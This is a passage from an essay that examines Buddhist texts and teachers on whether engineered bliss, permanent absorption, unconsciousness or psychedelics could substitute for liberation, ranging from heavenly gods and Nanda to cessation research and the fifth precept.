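A device that induces absorption is plausible. Jhourney's founders began by trying to build a headset, and Yang and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that magnetic stimulation or focused ultrasound might help people enter these states. The imaginary device goes further by keeping its user in absorption permanently.

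By Buddhist standards, permanent meditative absorption would be better than permanent pleasure. Someone with a pleasure implant could still grasp at their bliss and resent their neighbours, whereas absorption suspends sensual desire and ill will for as long as it lasts. Someone in permanent absorption would not suffer in any ordinary sense, and they would be awake, unlike someone permanently unconscious.

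Buddhists reply that absorption suppresses greed without removing it. In the *Visuddhimagga*, Buddhaghosa compares suppression to a pot that holds down the weed on a pond. When somebody lifts the pot, the weed comes back. So permanent absorption, like permanent pleasure, protects its user only while the device works. A breakdown would be particularly hard on someone who had never learned to meditate, because they could not return to absorption by themselves.

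A person whose absorption never ends is still not liberated. They are like a man with a severe peanut allergy who lives in a house that no peanut will ever enter. He will never have a reaction, and a cure would only allow him to go out safely.

Liberation, unlike absorption, is meant to last through ordinary activity. The Buddha went in and out of absorption all his life. In between he taught, begged for food and lay down when his back hurt, and according to the texts he was no less free at those times. Someone who has only absorption is at peace only while absorbed, and during that time they cannot cook for their friends or notice that a child is crying. A hedonist need not consider this a loss for someone using engineered bliss, but anyone who values what people do for each other has an independent objection, and a Mahāyāna Buddhist would probably put it first.

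Engineered absorption may have another drawback, which would matter only to someone who wants liberation. According to the Buddhist commentaries, meditators must leave absorption before they can examine it, though other Buddhists read the discourses as allowing some insight within the state. If the commentaries are right, a device that kept its user in absorption permanently would make insight impossible, leaving the user further from awakening than a person in ordinary discomfort.

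Buddhaghosa tells of an elder, Mahānāga, whose mind had been calm for so long that he believed he had been an arahant for sixty years. A former pupil who suspected otherwise asked him to use his meditative powers to conjure a trumpeting white elephant and make it charge at them. The elder did so, then jumped up to run in fright. The pupil caught him by the robe and asked whether an arahant could be afraid. Mahānāga then asked for instruction, began walking meditation, and became an arahant at the third step. If he had been in permanent absorption, he would never have felt the fear that showed him he still needed instruction.

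## Why are blissful gods thought to be badly placed?

Early Buddhists believed in gods who lived in bliss for very long periods, and they held firm views about how such a life affects someone.

Buddhist gods (devas) were once people or animals. They reached heaven through good deeds or meditation, and one day they will die and be reborn elsewhere. The Buddha often described heaven to lay people as a reward for generosity and good conduct, but Buddhists regard the gods as badly placed to attain liberation.

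### How long heaven lasts

The lower heavens offer pleasures of the senses, such as palaces, music and beautiful companions. Higher heavens match the four absorptions, and a meditator who savours an absorption and still has it at death goes to the matching heaven. In dhamma.gift's *Difference (1)*, the Buddha says that life lasts one eon in the heaven of the first absorption, two in the second, four in the third and 500 in the fourth. In another discourse he says that if a man brushed a mountain with a fine cloth once every hundred years, the mountain would wear away before an eon was over.

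Later Theravāda scholars worked out their own figures, which do not always match the Buddha's. For example, they gave the three heavens of the third absorption lifespans of 16, 32 and 64 eons, where he gave four. The exact numbers hardly matter, but life is by far the longest in the heaven of the fourth absorption, where feeling is neutral. By the Buddha's figures, a hedonist would have to choose between four eons of pleasure and 500 of calm.

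When their time in heaven runs out, ordinary people go to hell, to the animal realm or to the realm of afflicted spirits. According to the commentary, this fall comes in some later life, not necessarily the next, because they never got rid of old deeds that lead to hell. A stay in heaven does not remove those deeds. In a discourse published on Access to Insight, even people who reach the first of these heavens by filling their minds with goodwill live there just as long and then fall in the same way.

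### The god who thought he was permanent

Baka, a god of the Brahmā class, rules a heaven of the first absorption. In dhamma.gift's *Brahmanimantanikasutta*, he welcomes the Buddha and tells him that this realm is everlasting, that nobody in it is born or dies, and that there is no escape beyond it. The Buddha replies that Baka died in a higher heaven and was reborn in this one, where he has lived so long that he has forgotten the higher one.

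Baka's error resembles that of the elder Mahānāga, who mistook sixty years of calm for awakening. In both cases a pleasant state had lasted so long that it seemed final. A person with a bliss implant might make the same error after thirty years, and their assurance that the bliss would never end would be no more reliable than Baka's. But a user who knew how long the implant's battery would last would not make this error.

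Māra, the tempter of Buddhist legend, speaks through one of Baka's courtiers. When he cannot frighten the Buddha into obeying Baka, he advises him not to teach and to remain "inactive, devoted to a pleasant abiding here and now". The Buddha answers that Māra says this without compassion, because he fears that people who hear the teaching will escape him. So the storytellers saw private bliss as a temptation even for someone whose craving had ended, since other people still needed help.

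Many gods share Baka's belief. In dhamma.gift's *The Lion*, the Buddha compares his teaching to a lion's roar, which sends other animals into their holes and makes even tethered elephants break their ropes and run. Gods who are long-lived, beautiful and very happy are similarly terrified when they hear him, because they had thought they were permanent. According to the commentary, gods who are already disciples are an exception, and the arahants among them feel no fear.

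The gods' happiness depended partly on a false belief, and learning the truth was enough to spoil it. Happiness from the imaginary implant for permanent pleasure would be more secure, because by definition the implant would keep its user happy whatever the news.

A story in the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, also on Access to Insight, describes a blissful god who becomes unhappy without hearing any bad news. When the world begins to form again after its destruction, he appears alone in an empty palace, where he feeds on rapture and glows with his own light. After a very long time he grows dissatisfied and agitated, and wishes for company. Others do arrive, but only because their time in a higher heaven has run out, and he concludes that he created them. The story mocks the idea of a creator god, but its tellers also took for granted that someone could live on rapture and still become restless.

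### Beings without perception

Buddhist cosmology includes a class of gods who perceive nothing, which is the nearest it comes to permanent unconsciousness. According to the *Brahmajāla Sutta*, these gods die as soon as a perception arises in them. One of them may later be reborn as a human, take up meditation and remember the moment when perception arose, but nothing earlier. He then concludes that he and the world arose without a cause.

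Patrul Rinpoche, a nineteenth-century Tibetan teacher, explains in *The Freedoms and Advantages* that people end up in this condition by meditating on the absence of all mental activity, good or bad, which they believe is liberation. They spend eons in a blank state and are reborn in the lower realms when the effect of their meditation is used up.

For such a being, the eons presumably pass like an operation under general anaesthetic. It feels no pain, but it wakes with the same tendencies as before. The user of the imaginary device would never wake, so the device would forever postpone the trouble those tendencies cause.

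### Nanda and the nymphs

In Access to Insight's *Nanda Sutta*, the Buddha's half-brother Nanda is a monk who cannot stop thinking about a woman who asked him to come back soon. The Buddha takes him to the Heaven of the Thirty-three, one of the sensual heavens, and shows him five hundred nymphs. Nanda admits that beside them the woman looks like a mutilated monkey. The Buddha guarantees him the nymphs if he stays a monk, and Nanda agrees. The other monks find out and call him a hireling. Ashamed, he goes off to practise alone and becomes an arahant. He then releases the Buddha from the promise, and the Buddha answers that Nanda's liberation had already done so.

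The poet Aśvaghoṣa retold the story in Sanskrit in the early centuries CE, and in his version Nanda needs an argument as well. In *Canto 11* of the poem, Ānanda compares him to a man who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder to have something to sit on, or one who wants to be ill because he enjoys the medicine. Ānanda says that Nanda has already won and lost such nymphs hundreds of times in past lives without ever being satisfied, and that heaven is like being let out of prison on bail. He recommends directing the mind inward, which he says brings a better enjoyment that needs no music or women and is available anywhere.

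Patrul's version relies on fear. After a visit to heaven, the Buddha takes Nanda to hell, where he finds attendants standing around an empty pot with a fire blazing in it. They tell him they are waiting for the Buddha's cousin Nanda, who will arrive when his time among the gods is over.

In all three versions, Nanda first commits himself to the monk's life because he expects pleasure, and the Buddha uses that expectation. Wanting bliss did not stop Nanda from becoming free. But if the Buddha had given him the nymphs on the first day, as an implant gives pleasure immediately, Nanda would have had little reason to meditate and might not have become free.

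### An unfavourable birth

In dhamma.gift's *Inopportune Moments*, the Buddha lists birth among "a certain order of long-lived devas" as one of eight situations in which a person cannot practise. The other seven are being in hell, being an animal, being an afflicted spirit, living in a remote country that no Buddhist visits, holding badly mistaken views, lacking the intelligence to understand, and living when no buddha has taught.

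The Buddha does not say why these gods are on the list or mention comfort. The commentary identifies them as the beings without perception. Bodhi says the description also seems to fit the gods of the formless heavens, who have no bodies and so cannot hear anyone teach. On either interpretation, the problem is that nobody can teach them, which would also be true of an unconscious patient but not of a happy one.

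Tibetan teachers turned the list into an exercise. A student goes through the eight situations, notices that he is in none of them, and concludes that human life is a rare chance he should not waste. Patrul defines the long-lived gods narrowly here, as beings absorbed in mental blankness. But in a separate chapter he describes the gods of the sensual heavens, who have health, wealth and comfort all their lives and never think of practising.

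More recent teachers sometimes combine the two, as Zopa Rinpoche does in *The Perfect Human Rebirth*. He says that some long-lived gods are lost in a concentration like deep sleep, while others are so overwhelmed by pleasure that they cannot know what suffering is. He tells of a doctor so devoted to his teacher, Sāriputta, that he would jump down from his elephant to bow whenever he saw him. After the doctor died and became a god, Sāriputta visited him in heaven to continue his lessons, but the doctor raised one finger in greeting and ran off to play with his friends. Zopa Rinpoche compares him to students at Kopan, a monastery in Nepal, who say that their practice slips when they go home. He wants his readers to think, "How fortunate I am not to be a god."

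These teachers think people practise best when they suffer enough to see that something is wrong, but not so much that they can think of nothing else. They are not recommending pain, since hell is on the list as well.

### Does comfort remove the motive?

A story about Sakka, who rules the Heaven of the Thirty-three, shows comfort weakening his resolve even though he had already reached stream-entry, the first of the four stages of awakening. *Saṁyukta-āgama Studies* (Anālayo, 2015) compares the Pali version of the story with two that survive in Chinese. The monk Moggallāna goes to heaven to ask Sakka about a teaching on the end of craving that Sakka had received from the Buddha. In one Chinese version, he finds Sakka bathing with five hundred singing attendants. Sakka admits that the gods are attached to pleasure and sometimes forget things, and suggests that Moggallāna ask the Buddha instead.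 He then offers a tour of his new palace. In the Pali version, Sakka's excuse is that he has a lot to do.

Moggallāna decides that Sakka needs a shock and shakes the palace with his toe. In the Pali version, and in the other Chinese one, Sakka can then repeat the whole teaching. He still understood it, but his comfort had left him with no urgent reason to use it.

Sakka's earlier history complicates the lesson, because he was just as comfortable when he first went to see the Buddha. According to Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Sakka's Questions*, he had noticed the signs that a god is about to die, such as withering garlands and sweating armpits, and was frightened of losing his mansion and his coral tree. The Buddha, too, had three palaces before he left home, and by tradition he left because he realised that he would grow old, fall ill and die. Both went looking for a way out once they saw that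 their luxury would end, so the belief that comfort is secure, rather than comfort itself, may be what removes the motive to look for one.

### From heaven to the machine

The argument of these stories is that heavenly bliss depends on causes, such as good deeds or concentration, and stops when they run out. While it lasts, the gods keep their underlying tendencies and, because they are comfortable, have no motive to work on them. When the bliss stops, they are as prone to craving as before, and they fall.

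The claim that bliss depends on causes is the easiest one to apply to wireheading, because an implant needs electric current, a living body and somebody to maintain it.

The claim that tendencies remain applies to the devices for permanent pleasure, absorption and unconsciousness, but not to the other two devices, which change the tendencies.

The claim that blissful gods lack a motive to seek liberation may apply even more strongly to a person with a perfect implant. Sakka could still be startled, and the gods who heard the lion's roar could still be afraid, but nothing could disturb someone whose every moment was intensely pleasant. Pearce's gradients of bliss would leave more room for doubt, because a person whose mood still dipped could wonder why.

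However, losing a motive is bad only if there is still something to do. A woman who has just had lunch has no motive to look for a restaurant, and she is no worse off for it. Comfort harms the gods because their bliss will end and they could have used the time to prepare. If their bliss never ended, losing the motive would matter only if liberation were worth having even for someone who would never suffer again.

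The gods' fall is the hardest part to apply to wireheading, because falling into hell requires another life and accumulated past deeds. A user whose implant failed would only return to ordinary life, though that might be painful. Ānanda tells Nanda that the pain of falling from heaven is greater than the pleasure of having been there. Patrul describes a dying god whose friends throw flowers from a distance and then abandon him. The god laments for seven heavenly days, about 700 human years, in anguish worse than hell.

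If we simply add up pleasure and pain, it is hard to believe that seven days of anguish at the end of a god's life outweigh all the pleasure before them. By the traditional reckoning, life in the Heaven of the Thirty-three lasts 1,000 heavenly years of 360 days each, so seven days is about one part in fifty thousand. The anguish would have to be more than fifty thousand times as intense as the pleasure. Ānanda's comparison works only if he counts the bad lives that follow, or if a terrible ending makes a life worse by more than the ending's length would suggest.

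### Disciples who finish in heaven

The disciple who savours absorption lives in heaven for as many eons as the ordinary person who falls from it, yet he attains nibbāna there, so bliss does not by itself keep people from liberation. Sakka is another example, because he reached the first stage of awakening while he was a god.

If the disciple's understanding protects him, long bliss is dangerous for untrained people but fairly safe for trained ones. It would then matter a great deal whether someone gained insight before getting a pleasure implant. A person who already had insight might use one for years without harm, as long as it left them able to reflect, but a beginner would get stuck.

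### A heaven built for awakening

The other counterexample comes from Mahāyāna Buddhism. According to the *Sukhāvatīvyūha* sutras, the buddha Amitābha created a realm in the west named Sukhāvatī, the "land of bliss", usually known in English as the Pure Land. Its inhabitants do not suffer, and they live as long as they wish. Hundreds of millions of people in East Asia have hoped to be born there.

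Amitābha designed the Pure Land to avoid the problems of the other heavens. Its birds sing about the path to awakening, and everyone who hears the wind in its jewelled trees thinks of the Buddha and his teaching. Before he became a buddha, Amitābha vowed that people there would have no attachment to their own bodies and would be certain to reach nirvana. Bliss in the Pure Land therefore doesn't leave the underlying tendencies intact or remove the motive to practise, and people there don't later fall to a lower rebirth.

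If a place like the Pure Land is possible, bliss is compatible with progress towards awakening, and the trouble with the ordinary heavens is that they provide only pleasure. An engineer could take the Pure Land as a specification for a device that keeps its user happy while teaching them. Many Buddhists consider such a place conceivable, but that doesn't show anyone could build an equivalent, because the sutras credit the effect to Amitābha's extraordinary power. Theravādins also do not accept these scriptures.

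The longer sutra also describes people who reach the Pure Land while still doubting Amitābha's wisdom. They spend 500 years inside a palace with pleasures like those of the Thirty-three gods, but they cannot see Amitābha or hear him teach. The Buddha compares them to princes whose father, a great king, confines them to a jewelled room for offending him. They are bound with gold chains but given fine food and music. When the Buddha asks the bodhisattva Maitreya whether the princes would enjoy living there, Maitreya says they would look for someone to help them escape. Unlike Baka, who had forgotten that anywhere else existed, the princes can remember life outside the room.

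## How can nibbāna be happiness if nothing is felt?

The objections to heaven, and to an implant that imitates it, depend on Buddhists having something better to offer. But early Buddhists describe their goal as happiness without any feeling, and it isn't obvious how that differs from no happiness at all.

In *Unbinding*, a short discourse whose title is one English translation of nibbāna, Sāriputta tells some monks that nibbāna is pleasant. A monk named Udāyī asks what pleasure there can be in it when nothing is felt. Sāriputta replies, "Just that is the pleasure here, my friend: where there is nothing felt."

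### When pleasures get in the way

Sāriputta defends this by describing what disturbs a meditator in absorption. Someone in the first absorption has left sense pleasures behind, and if thoughts of them come back, they bother him as a pain would bother a healthy person. In the second absorption deliberate thought bothers him, and in the third rapture does. In the fourth, according to a note to the translation, he would disturb the stillness merely by noticing how equanimous he was. The formless attainments follow the same pattern. His reasoning has four steps:

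1. In each state, anything that intrudes from the state below is an affliction.
2. Every affliction is dukkha, as the Buddha had said.
3. Each state is therefore more pleasant than the one below, because the meditator has lost a source of affliction.
4. In the cessation of perception and feeling nothing remains that could intrude, so this is the most pleasant state of all.

The first step fits ordinary experience. People often don't realise that the noise of an extractor fan was bothering them until the fan switches off. Asparouhova had a similar experience with rapture, finding the first absorption sickly sweet after two days. But rapture bothers only meditators who are ready for something calmer, and the argument does not show that it was unpleasant while they were enjoying it.

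The argument is weakest at its last step. People enjoy the quiet after the fan stops because they notice it. The meditator can likewise feel relief at every earlier stage, but not once feeling has stopped. A Buddhist can answer that Sāriputta was rejecting the assumption behind this objection, that a state is good for someone only if it feels good. A man who has had a bad tooth out is better off even on days when he never thinks about his teeth, though he still has other things to enjoy on those days.

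### Pleasure without feeling

The Buddha makes a similar claim in Access to Insight's *Bahuvedaniya Sutta*, where he ranks ten pleasures. From lowest to highest, they are the pleasures of the senses, the four absorptions, the four formless attainments, and the cessation of perception and feeling. He expects wanderers from other sects to ask how cessation can be a pleasure, and tells his followers to reply that he does not use the word "pleasure" only for pleasant feeling.

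A note to Nyanaponika's translation, also on Access to Insight, gives the commentary's explanation that all ten pleasures are pleasures because they are free from pain, even though the first nine are felt and the tenth, cessation, is not.

This explains how the word can apply, but by the same definition a patient under anaesthetic has unfelt pleasure too. The definition also gives no reason to rank cessation highest, since someone in the third absorption is equally free from pain and also feels great pleasure. The ranking depends on Sāriputta's claim that even refined feelings are a disturbance.

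Greek philosophers had much the same argument. Epicurus held that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. The Cyrenaics, a rival school of hedonists, replied that the absence of pain is the condition of someone asleep.

### Before and after death

Much of the puzzle disappears for a living arahant, who still has feelings. In the *Itivuttaka*, a collection of short discourses in the Pali Canon, the Buddha distinguishes two forms of nibbāna. In nibbāna with remainder, greed, hatred and delusion have ended, but the arahant's senses still work and he feels pleasure and pain. Nibbāna without remainder comes when he dies, after which his feelings end for good and no new life follows.

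So Sāriputta cannot have meant that liberated people feel nothing. His answer applies most naturally to nibbāna after death, and to a temporary state that resembles it. A living arahant's happiness is easier to understand, because it is the ease of someone who no longer needs things to be different.

Permanent unconsciousness plainly does not give anyone nibbāna in life. It is much harder to say how it differs from nibbāna after death.

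### Stopping the mind for a week

The temporary state is the cessation attainment. Griffiths (1986), in *On Being Mindless*, sets out Buddhaghosa's instructions for entering it. A monk finishes his meal, washes his hands and feet, and sits down somewhere secluded. He enters the first absorption, comes out of it, and reflects that what he found there was impermanent, unsatisfactory and not a self. He does the same with each later state. After the last formless attainment, his mind continues for a moment or two and then stops. He decides beforehand how long to stay, traditionally up to seven days. Buddhaghosa says only people at the last two of the four stages of awakening can do this.

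A monk in this state could be mistaken for a corpse. In a discourse from the Majjhima Nikāya, Sāriputta explains to a monk named Koṭṭhita how the two differ. Both have lost their bodily, verbal and mental functions, which Buddhaghosa takes to mean breathing, reasoning, and perception and feeling. But the meditator still has the vitality and warmth that the corpse has lost, and his senses are unusually clear, while the corpse's have broken up. Buddhaghosa compares the meditator's life to embers under ash, and his senses to a mirror kept in a bag inside a box, where no dust can reach it.

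Buddhaghosa also tells of an elder, again named Mahānāga, who was in cessation when the meditation hall caught fire. The other monks fled. Villagers put out the fire, cleared away the ashes, made repairs and scattered flowers around him, and he did not stir until the time he had set.

### Why cessation is not enough

If cessation were liberation, there would be a strong case for counting permanent unconsciousness as liberation too. Some early passages come close to equating cessation with liberation. Griffiths cites one discourse that ranks cessation above knowledge and vision, and another that identifies it with nibbāna in the present life. But at the end of *Unbinding*, Sāriputta says that the meditator's defilements end when he sees with discernment, so on this account cessation alone does not free him.

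Griffiths thinks cessation and discernment are incompatible, because an unconscious person cannot discern anything. In his view, early Buddhists had two methods, each based on a different diagnosis of suffering. In the first, suffering comes from ignorance, and the cure is to analyse experience. In the second, it comes from attachment, and the cure is to withdraw from the world until no experience is left, a process that naturally ends in cessation. Griffiths suggests that once Buddhists had decided that liberation requires understanding, somebody added a clause about wisdom to passages that had been purely about withdrawal.

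Buddhaghosa tried to unite concentration and insight by requiring mastery of both before anyone could enter cessation. Griffiths doubts that cessation requires insight. He compares it to running a four-minute mile, which a runner can do without knowing how the body processes oxygen. He had already argued in *Concentration or Insight* (1981) that such attempts to reconcile the two methods fail.

Griffiths admits that the details of this history are lost. A defender of the tradition can also reply that the discernment comes afterwards, when the monk reflects that even consciousness stopped when its conditions did. Cessation would then be useful, like absorption, as something to examine. If Buddhaghosa is right that only people who are already free or nearly so can enter cessation, it cannot be what liberates them.

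Buddhists also disagreed about whether the mind stops completely, since they had to explain how it starts again. Griffiths follows the Indian debate in his article *On being mindless* (1983), which has the same title as his later book. The Vaibhāṣikas said that the last thought before cessation causes the first one after it, even across a gap of days. The Sautrāntikas said that the mind leaves seeds in the living body. The Yogācārins and a thinker named Vasumitra held that some hidden form of mind continues throughout.

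The philosopher Ghoṣaka objected to Vasumitra that consciousness always involves contact and contact causes feeling, so feeling could not have ceased if any consciousness remained. Vasumitra answered that contact need not produce feeling, just as feeling does not produce craving in an arahant. If he was right, a person could feel nothing and still have some consciousness.

### Cessation in the scanner

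A few living meditators say they can enter this state. *Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) describes one who planned to stay in it for 90 minutes. The researchers noticed no movement of the body or eyes. At around 90 minutes the meditator's heart rate rose by ten beats a minute, and at 104 minutes their eyes opened. Some practitioners say that the body cools and the heart slows, as in hibernation, but this meditator's breathing and heart rate were otherwise unchanged. The brain's alpha rhythm was less synchronised than during waking rest or a nap. The anaesthetics propofol and ketamine also reduce this synchrony.

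Later recordings look less like anaesthesia. In *Neuroelectrophysiological correlates of extended cessation of consciousness in advanced meditators*, a study of five people, brain activity tended to become more complex during cessation, unlike in sleep or under anaesthetic.

Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men who had practised for roughly 9,000 to 35,000 hours. Each man spent three sessions of about fifteen minutes in cessation and, for comparison, did counting and memory tasks. During cessation, activity became more synchronised within parts of the visual cortex and less synchronised within areas involved in bodily feeling, value and memory. The researchers conclude that experience can stop without a general shutdown of the brain. However, one man, who enters cessation by a different method,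 showed the opposite pattern in some areas.

All these conclusions depend on what the meditators say afterwards. Essentia Foundation's *When even awareness stops* raises the serious objection that a person can report only that they do not remember being conscious. Yang and colleagues found less synchrony in areas including the hippocampus, which helps form memories, so the men may have had experiences they failed to store.

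Even if the reports are accurate, what the meditators value comes after they wake. They describe clarity, vivid senses, lasting peace and sometimes joy. Someone who never woke up would get none of these benefits. *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* (2026) treats cessation as a passing state and suggests that what matters may be a lasting change that cessation triggers in how the brain processes the self.

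### What is nibbāna?

The simplest interpretation is that nibbāna is an absence. The Sautrāntikas held that it is no more a thing than the going out of a lamp is. This fits Sāriputta's definition of nibbāna as the destruction of lust, hatred and delusion, as well as the word itself, which suggests a fire going out.

Theravāda commentators hold instead that nibbāna is an uncaused, unchanging reality. They rely on a passage in the *Udāna*, another early collection, where the Buddha says there is something unborn and unconditioned, without which nobody could escape from what is born. On this view, the mind encounters nibbāna at the moment of awakening, somewhat as the eye encounters a colour. Buddhaghosa argues that practice would be futile if there were nothing for it to reach. But an absence can be worth working for, as it is when people work hard to pay off their debts.

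A third interpretation is that nibbāna is a kind of consciousness. Thanissaro, for example, points to passages, including one in the story of Baka, about a consciousness "without surface", which he takes to be independent of the six senses. In Access to Insight's *Sariputta Sutta*, Sāriputta recalls a concentration in which he perceived neither this world nor the next, but perceived "The cessation of becoming — Unbinding". One such perception followed another, like flames in a fire of woodchips.

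This is good evidence that early Buddhists thought a living person could be aware of nibbāna, but it does not show that nibbāna is itself awareness. Perceptions that arise and cease are clearly conditioned. Critics add that a consciousness that outlasts the arahant's death sounds like the view the Buddha rebuked Sāti for holding.

The Buddha refused to say whether a liberated person exists after death. When a wanderer named Vacchagotta pressed him, he asked which direction a fire goes when it goes out. His reply suggests that some questions have no correct answer because they assume something false. This is a more modest claim than the position Griffiths reports as orthodox, that no view about nibbāna is true. Griffiths points out that this position would then be false as well.

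### Would anaesthesia do as well?

Suppose a doctor offers a patient dreamless sleep until death. Doctors already do something like this for some dying people whose distress they cannot relieve any other way. If unfelt happiness is only the absence of painful feeling, the sleeping patient has as much of it as an arahant who has died.

Buddhists usually reply that the patient, like the gods without perception, would take the same underlying tendencies into another life. This is a good answer only if there is another life. The philosopher Jan Westerhoff has argued that if there isn't, death itself would end suffering.

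Buddhists can also question the patient's motive. Someone who asks for permanent sleep because they cannot bear to feel anything may be acting on the craving for non-existence. This is a reason for the patient to reconsider, but it does not show that they would be badly off once asleep.

A better reply is based on the life an arahant leads before death. By tradition, the Buddha lived for about 45 years after his awakening and spent much of that time walking from town to town and teaching, even though he called cessation the highest pleasure. If unfelt happiness had been the only thing worth having, he should have stayed in cessation for as long as his body could stand it. He evidently thought helping others was worth leaving it for. This reply is less persuasive to someone who thinks only the absence of suffering matters, or to a tranquilist, who holds that a state without any craving for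 change cannot be improved.

The comparison between permanent unconsciousness and liberation therefore depends on what nibbāna is. If it is the absence of greed, hatred and delusion, the sleeper does not have it, because those tendencies are only dormant. But if no other life follows, neither the sleeper nor the dead arahant experiences anything, so the arahant is better off only for the years when he was awake and free.

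If nibbāna is an unconditioned reality, the sleeper does not encounter it, because an unconscious mind encounters nothing. Neither does the arahant after death, whose mind has also stopped. The unconditioned would still exist, but it would do so whether or not the sleeper had ever practised. The arahant's advantage is again something he had while alive, in this case his knowledge of nibbāna.

The dead arahant is clearly better off than the permanently unconscious patient only if nibbāna is a consciousness that survives death, which is probably the hardest interpretation to defend from the early texts. Buddhists who reject both this interpretation and rebirth should concede that permanent unconsciousness would end the patient's suffering. They can still advise against it for anyone who has a chance of being free while awake.

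## Can drugs serve the path to awakening?

Some Buddhists think drugs can help a person reach awakening. They usually mean psychedelics, such as LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and ayahuasca (an Amazonian brew containing DMT), rather than drugs people take mainly for pleasure, such as heroin. Psychedelics alter perception and can make the sense of being a separate self fade for a few hours. Other Buddhists answer that their ethical code forbids these drugs.

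### What the fifth precept forbids

Lay Buddhists undertake five precepts. The first four are to refrain from killing, stealing, sexual misconduct and lying. The fifth, in Bodhi's translation, is to "abstain from fermented and distilled intoxicants which are the basis for heedlessness" (quoted in Sarbacker, *On the Borderlands of Religion and Science*, 2025).

In Pali, most of this is one long compound. Surā and meraya are alcoholic drinks, majja is an intoxicant, and pamāda is heedlessness. Jayarava (2010), in *The Fifth Precept*, points out that the first words lack the endings showing how they fit together, so majja could be a third kind of drink, a general term for the first two, or a term for anything that intoxicates.

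The precept may ban only alcohol, because it causes heedlessness, or it may ban anything that makes people heedless. A sign saying "No dogs, which frighten the sheep" is ambiguous in the same way. A walker with a noisy drone obeys the sign if it bans only dogs, but breaks it if it bans anything that frightens sheep.

Mike Crowley, a British lama in the Tibetan tradition, told Spirituality + Health that the fifth precept prohibits "alcohol and only alcohol", but added that he would put opiates, ketamine and barbiturates in the same category, so he judges drugs partly by their effects. According to Sarbacker, most Buddhists, traditional and contemporary, read the precept broadly and include tobacco, betel, narcotics and psychedelics. But a broad reading can also be more permissive. Allan Badiner, a Zen practitioner, told Tricycle that the precept exists to help people keep the other four, and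 that a glass of wine or a shared joint is no problem for someone who can stay focused on kindness and wisdom.

A story from the monastic code gives the Buddha's reason for the rule against alcohol. A monk named Sāgata had used his meditative powers to overcome a fire-breathing serpent. Grateful townspeople gave him liquor at every house, and he collapsed at the town gate. The other monks carried him back and laid him down with his head towards the Buddha, but he turned around and slept with his feet towards the Buddha, which was very rude. The Buddha asked whether Sāgata could now overcome even a salamander. The story suggests that alcohol took away the self-control Sāgata had spent years developing, but not that alcohol is evil.

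Monks and nuns who drink alcohol commit a minor offence, even if they didn't know the drink was alcoholic, and clear it by confessing. Lay people take the precept against intoxicants voluntarily, as a training rule, and nobody punishes them for breaking it. Tricycle's *The Fifth Precept* says that every school allows painkillers taken as prescribed and medicines containing alcohol. It also says that most traditional Theravādins consider hallucinogens a clear violation, while opinion in Mahāyāna varies.

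Sarbacker uses the medical exception to defend some psychedelic treatment. If a monk may take an opioid after surgery, he may presumably take psilocybin for severe depression, with the intoxication as a side effect. A healthy person who takes it for a spiritual experience is harder to defend. But the distinction between treatment and enhancement is awkward for Buddhists, who compare their path to a cure and regard everyone who is not awakened as ill.

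### A breach, a door or an aid

The Dalai Lama had offered to be the first patient for an electrode, but he was much less enthusiastic about psychedelics. At a talk in California in 2009, he said that from what he had heard, they seem to produce more illusions, and that people already have plenty of those. This is consistent with his earlier condition that a treatment must not numb the critical faculties. He also said that serious practice should not rely on external methods or substances, which is harder to reconcile with his offer to have an electrode implanted, unless he was mostly joking.

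Ajahn Sucitto, a former abbot of Cittaviveka Monastery in England, took psychedelics in his early twenties. In Pistono's *The New Wave of Psychedelics in Buddhist Practice*, he says they make the mind passive and show that the world of the senses is a kind of spell, but not how the spell works or how to escape it. He needed about five years of training to clear the main effects of roughly as many years of drug use. Vince Cullen, who teaches Buddhist groups for people recovering from addiction, writes in *Psychedelics in Buddhist practice* that it would be dangerous for him to use intoxicants and irresponsible to encourage others to use them.

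The Zen teacher Brad Warner objects for a different reason. People often compare drugs to a helicopter that takes you to the top of a mountain, where you get the same view as a climber. Warner replies in Tricycle that the view is not the same, because the passenger has missed the climb and would be helpless without the helicopter. His argument works only if the aim is to become able to climb, since a tourist who just wants to see the valley loses nothing. Most Buddhists would say that this is the aim, because insight is supposed to change a person permanently.

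A middle position is that psychedelics can help people start on the path to awakening but are not a path themselves. Many Western teachers first became interested in Buddhism after taking LSD in the 1960s and later stopped using it. Alan Watts, who helped to popularise Zen in the United States, said that people who had got the message from psychedelics should hang up the phone. Badiner and the artist Alex Grey collected views from all sides in *Zig Zag Zen* (2002), still the best-known book on the subject. Chris Kelley, co-founder of Psychedelic Sangha, says that most American Buddhist communities still accept psychedelics as a way onto the path, but not as a tool for people already on it.

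Kelley wants them to go further, and his organisation held a conference in New York in February 2025 that drew more than 600 people. Pistono (2025), in *Attitudes are shifting about Buddhism and Psychedelics*, reports that speakers there had moved from asking whether to use psychedelics to asking how. Robert Thurman, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, said they speed up what otherwise takes many years of meditation, provided the person is prepared. Spring Washam, an American teacher, runs fourteen-night retreats in Peru, where she explains the five precepts on the first evening and people drink ayahuasca on eight nights. She doesn't think ayahuasca will enlighten anyone, but she has met experienced meditators who stopped developing years ago and thinks it can give them a jolt.

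Kokyo Henkel, a Zen priest, judges a drug by whether it makes people more careless and harmful or more open-hearted. In The Microdose's *You can be humbled by a trip*, he says that a drug can give beginners a taste of what Buddhists mean by having no separate self. Similarly, the Buddha taught his monks to judge a pleasant feeling by whether it made unskilful qualities grow or shrink.

All the teachers at the conference were Western, and no monastics from traditionally Buddhist cultures attended, so it did not represent Buddhism as a whole. Lion's Roar's *Psychedelics & Buddhism* describes the clergy and teachers who support psychedelics as a minority. D. E. Osto's book *Altered States* (2016) argues that altered states have always been at the core of Buddhist meditation, but Osto's talk at the conference classed psychedelic Buddhism as heterodox.

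### Did tantric yogis take psychedelics?

Supporters would have a stronger case if Buddhists had used psychedelics all along. They usually look for evidence in Vajrayāna, the tantric form of Mahāyāna that developed in India and spread to Tibet. Vajrayāna rituals deliberately include forbidden things such as meat and alcohol. At the conference, Crowley and the scholar Ian Baker pointed to mind-altering mixtures in the eighth- or ninth-century *Hevajra Tantra*. Baker also described a fourteenth-century Tibetan text about putting a substance into the eye through a vulture's quill.

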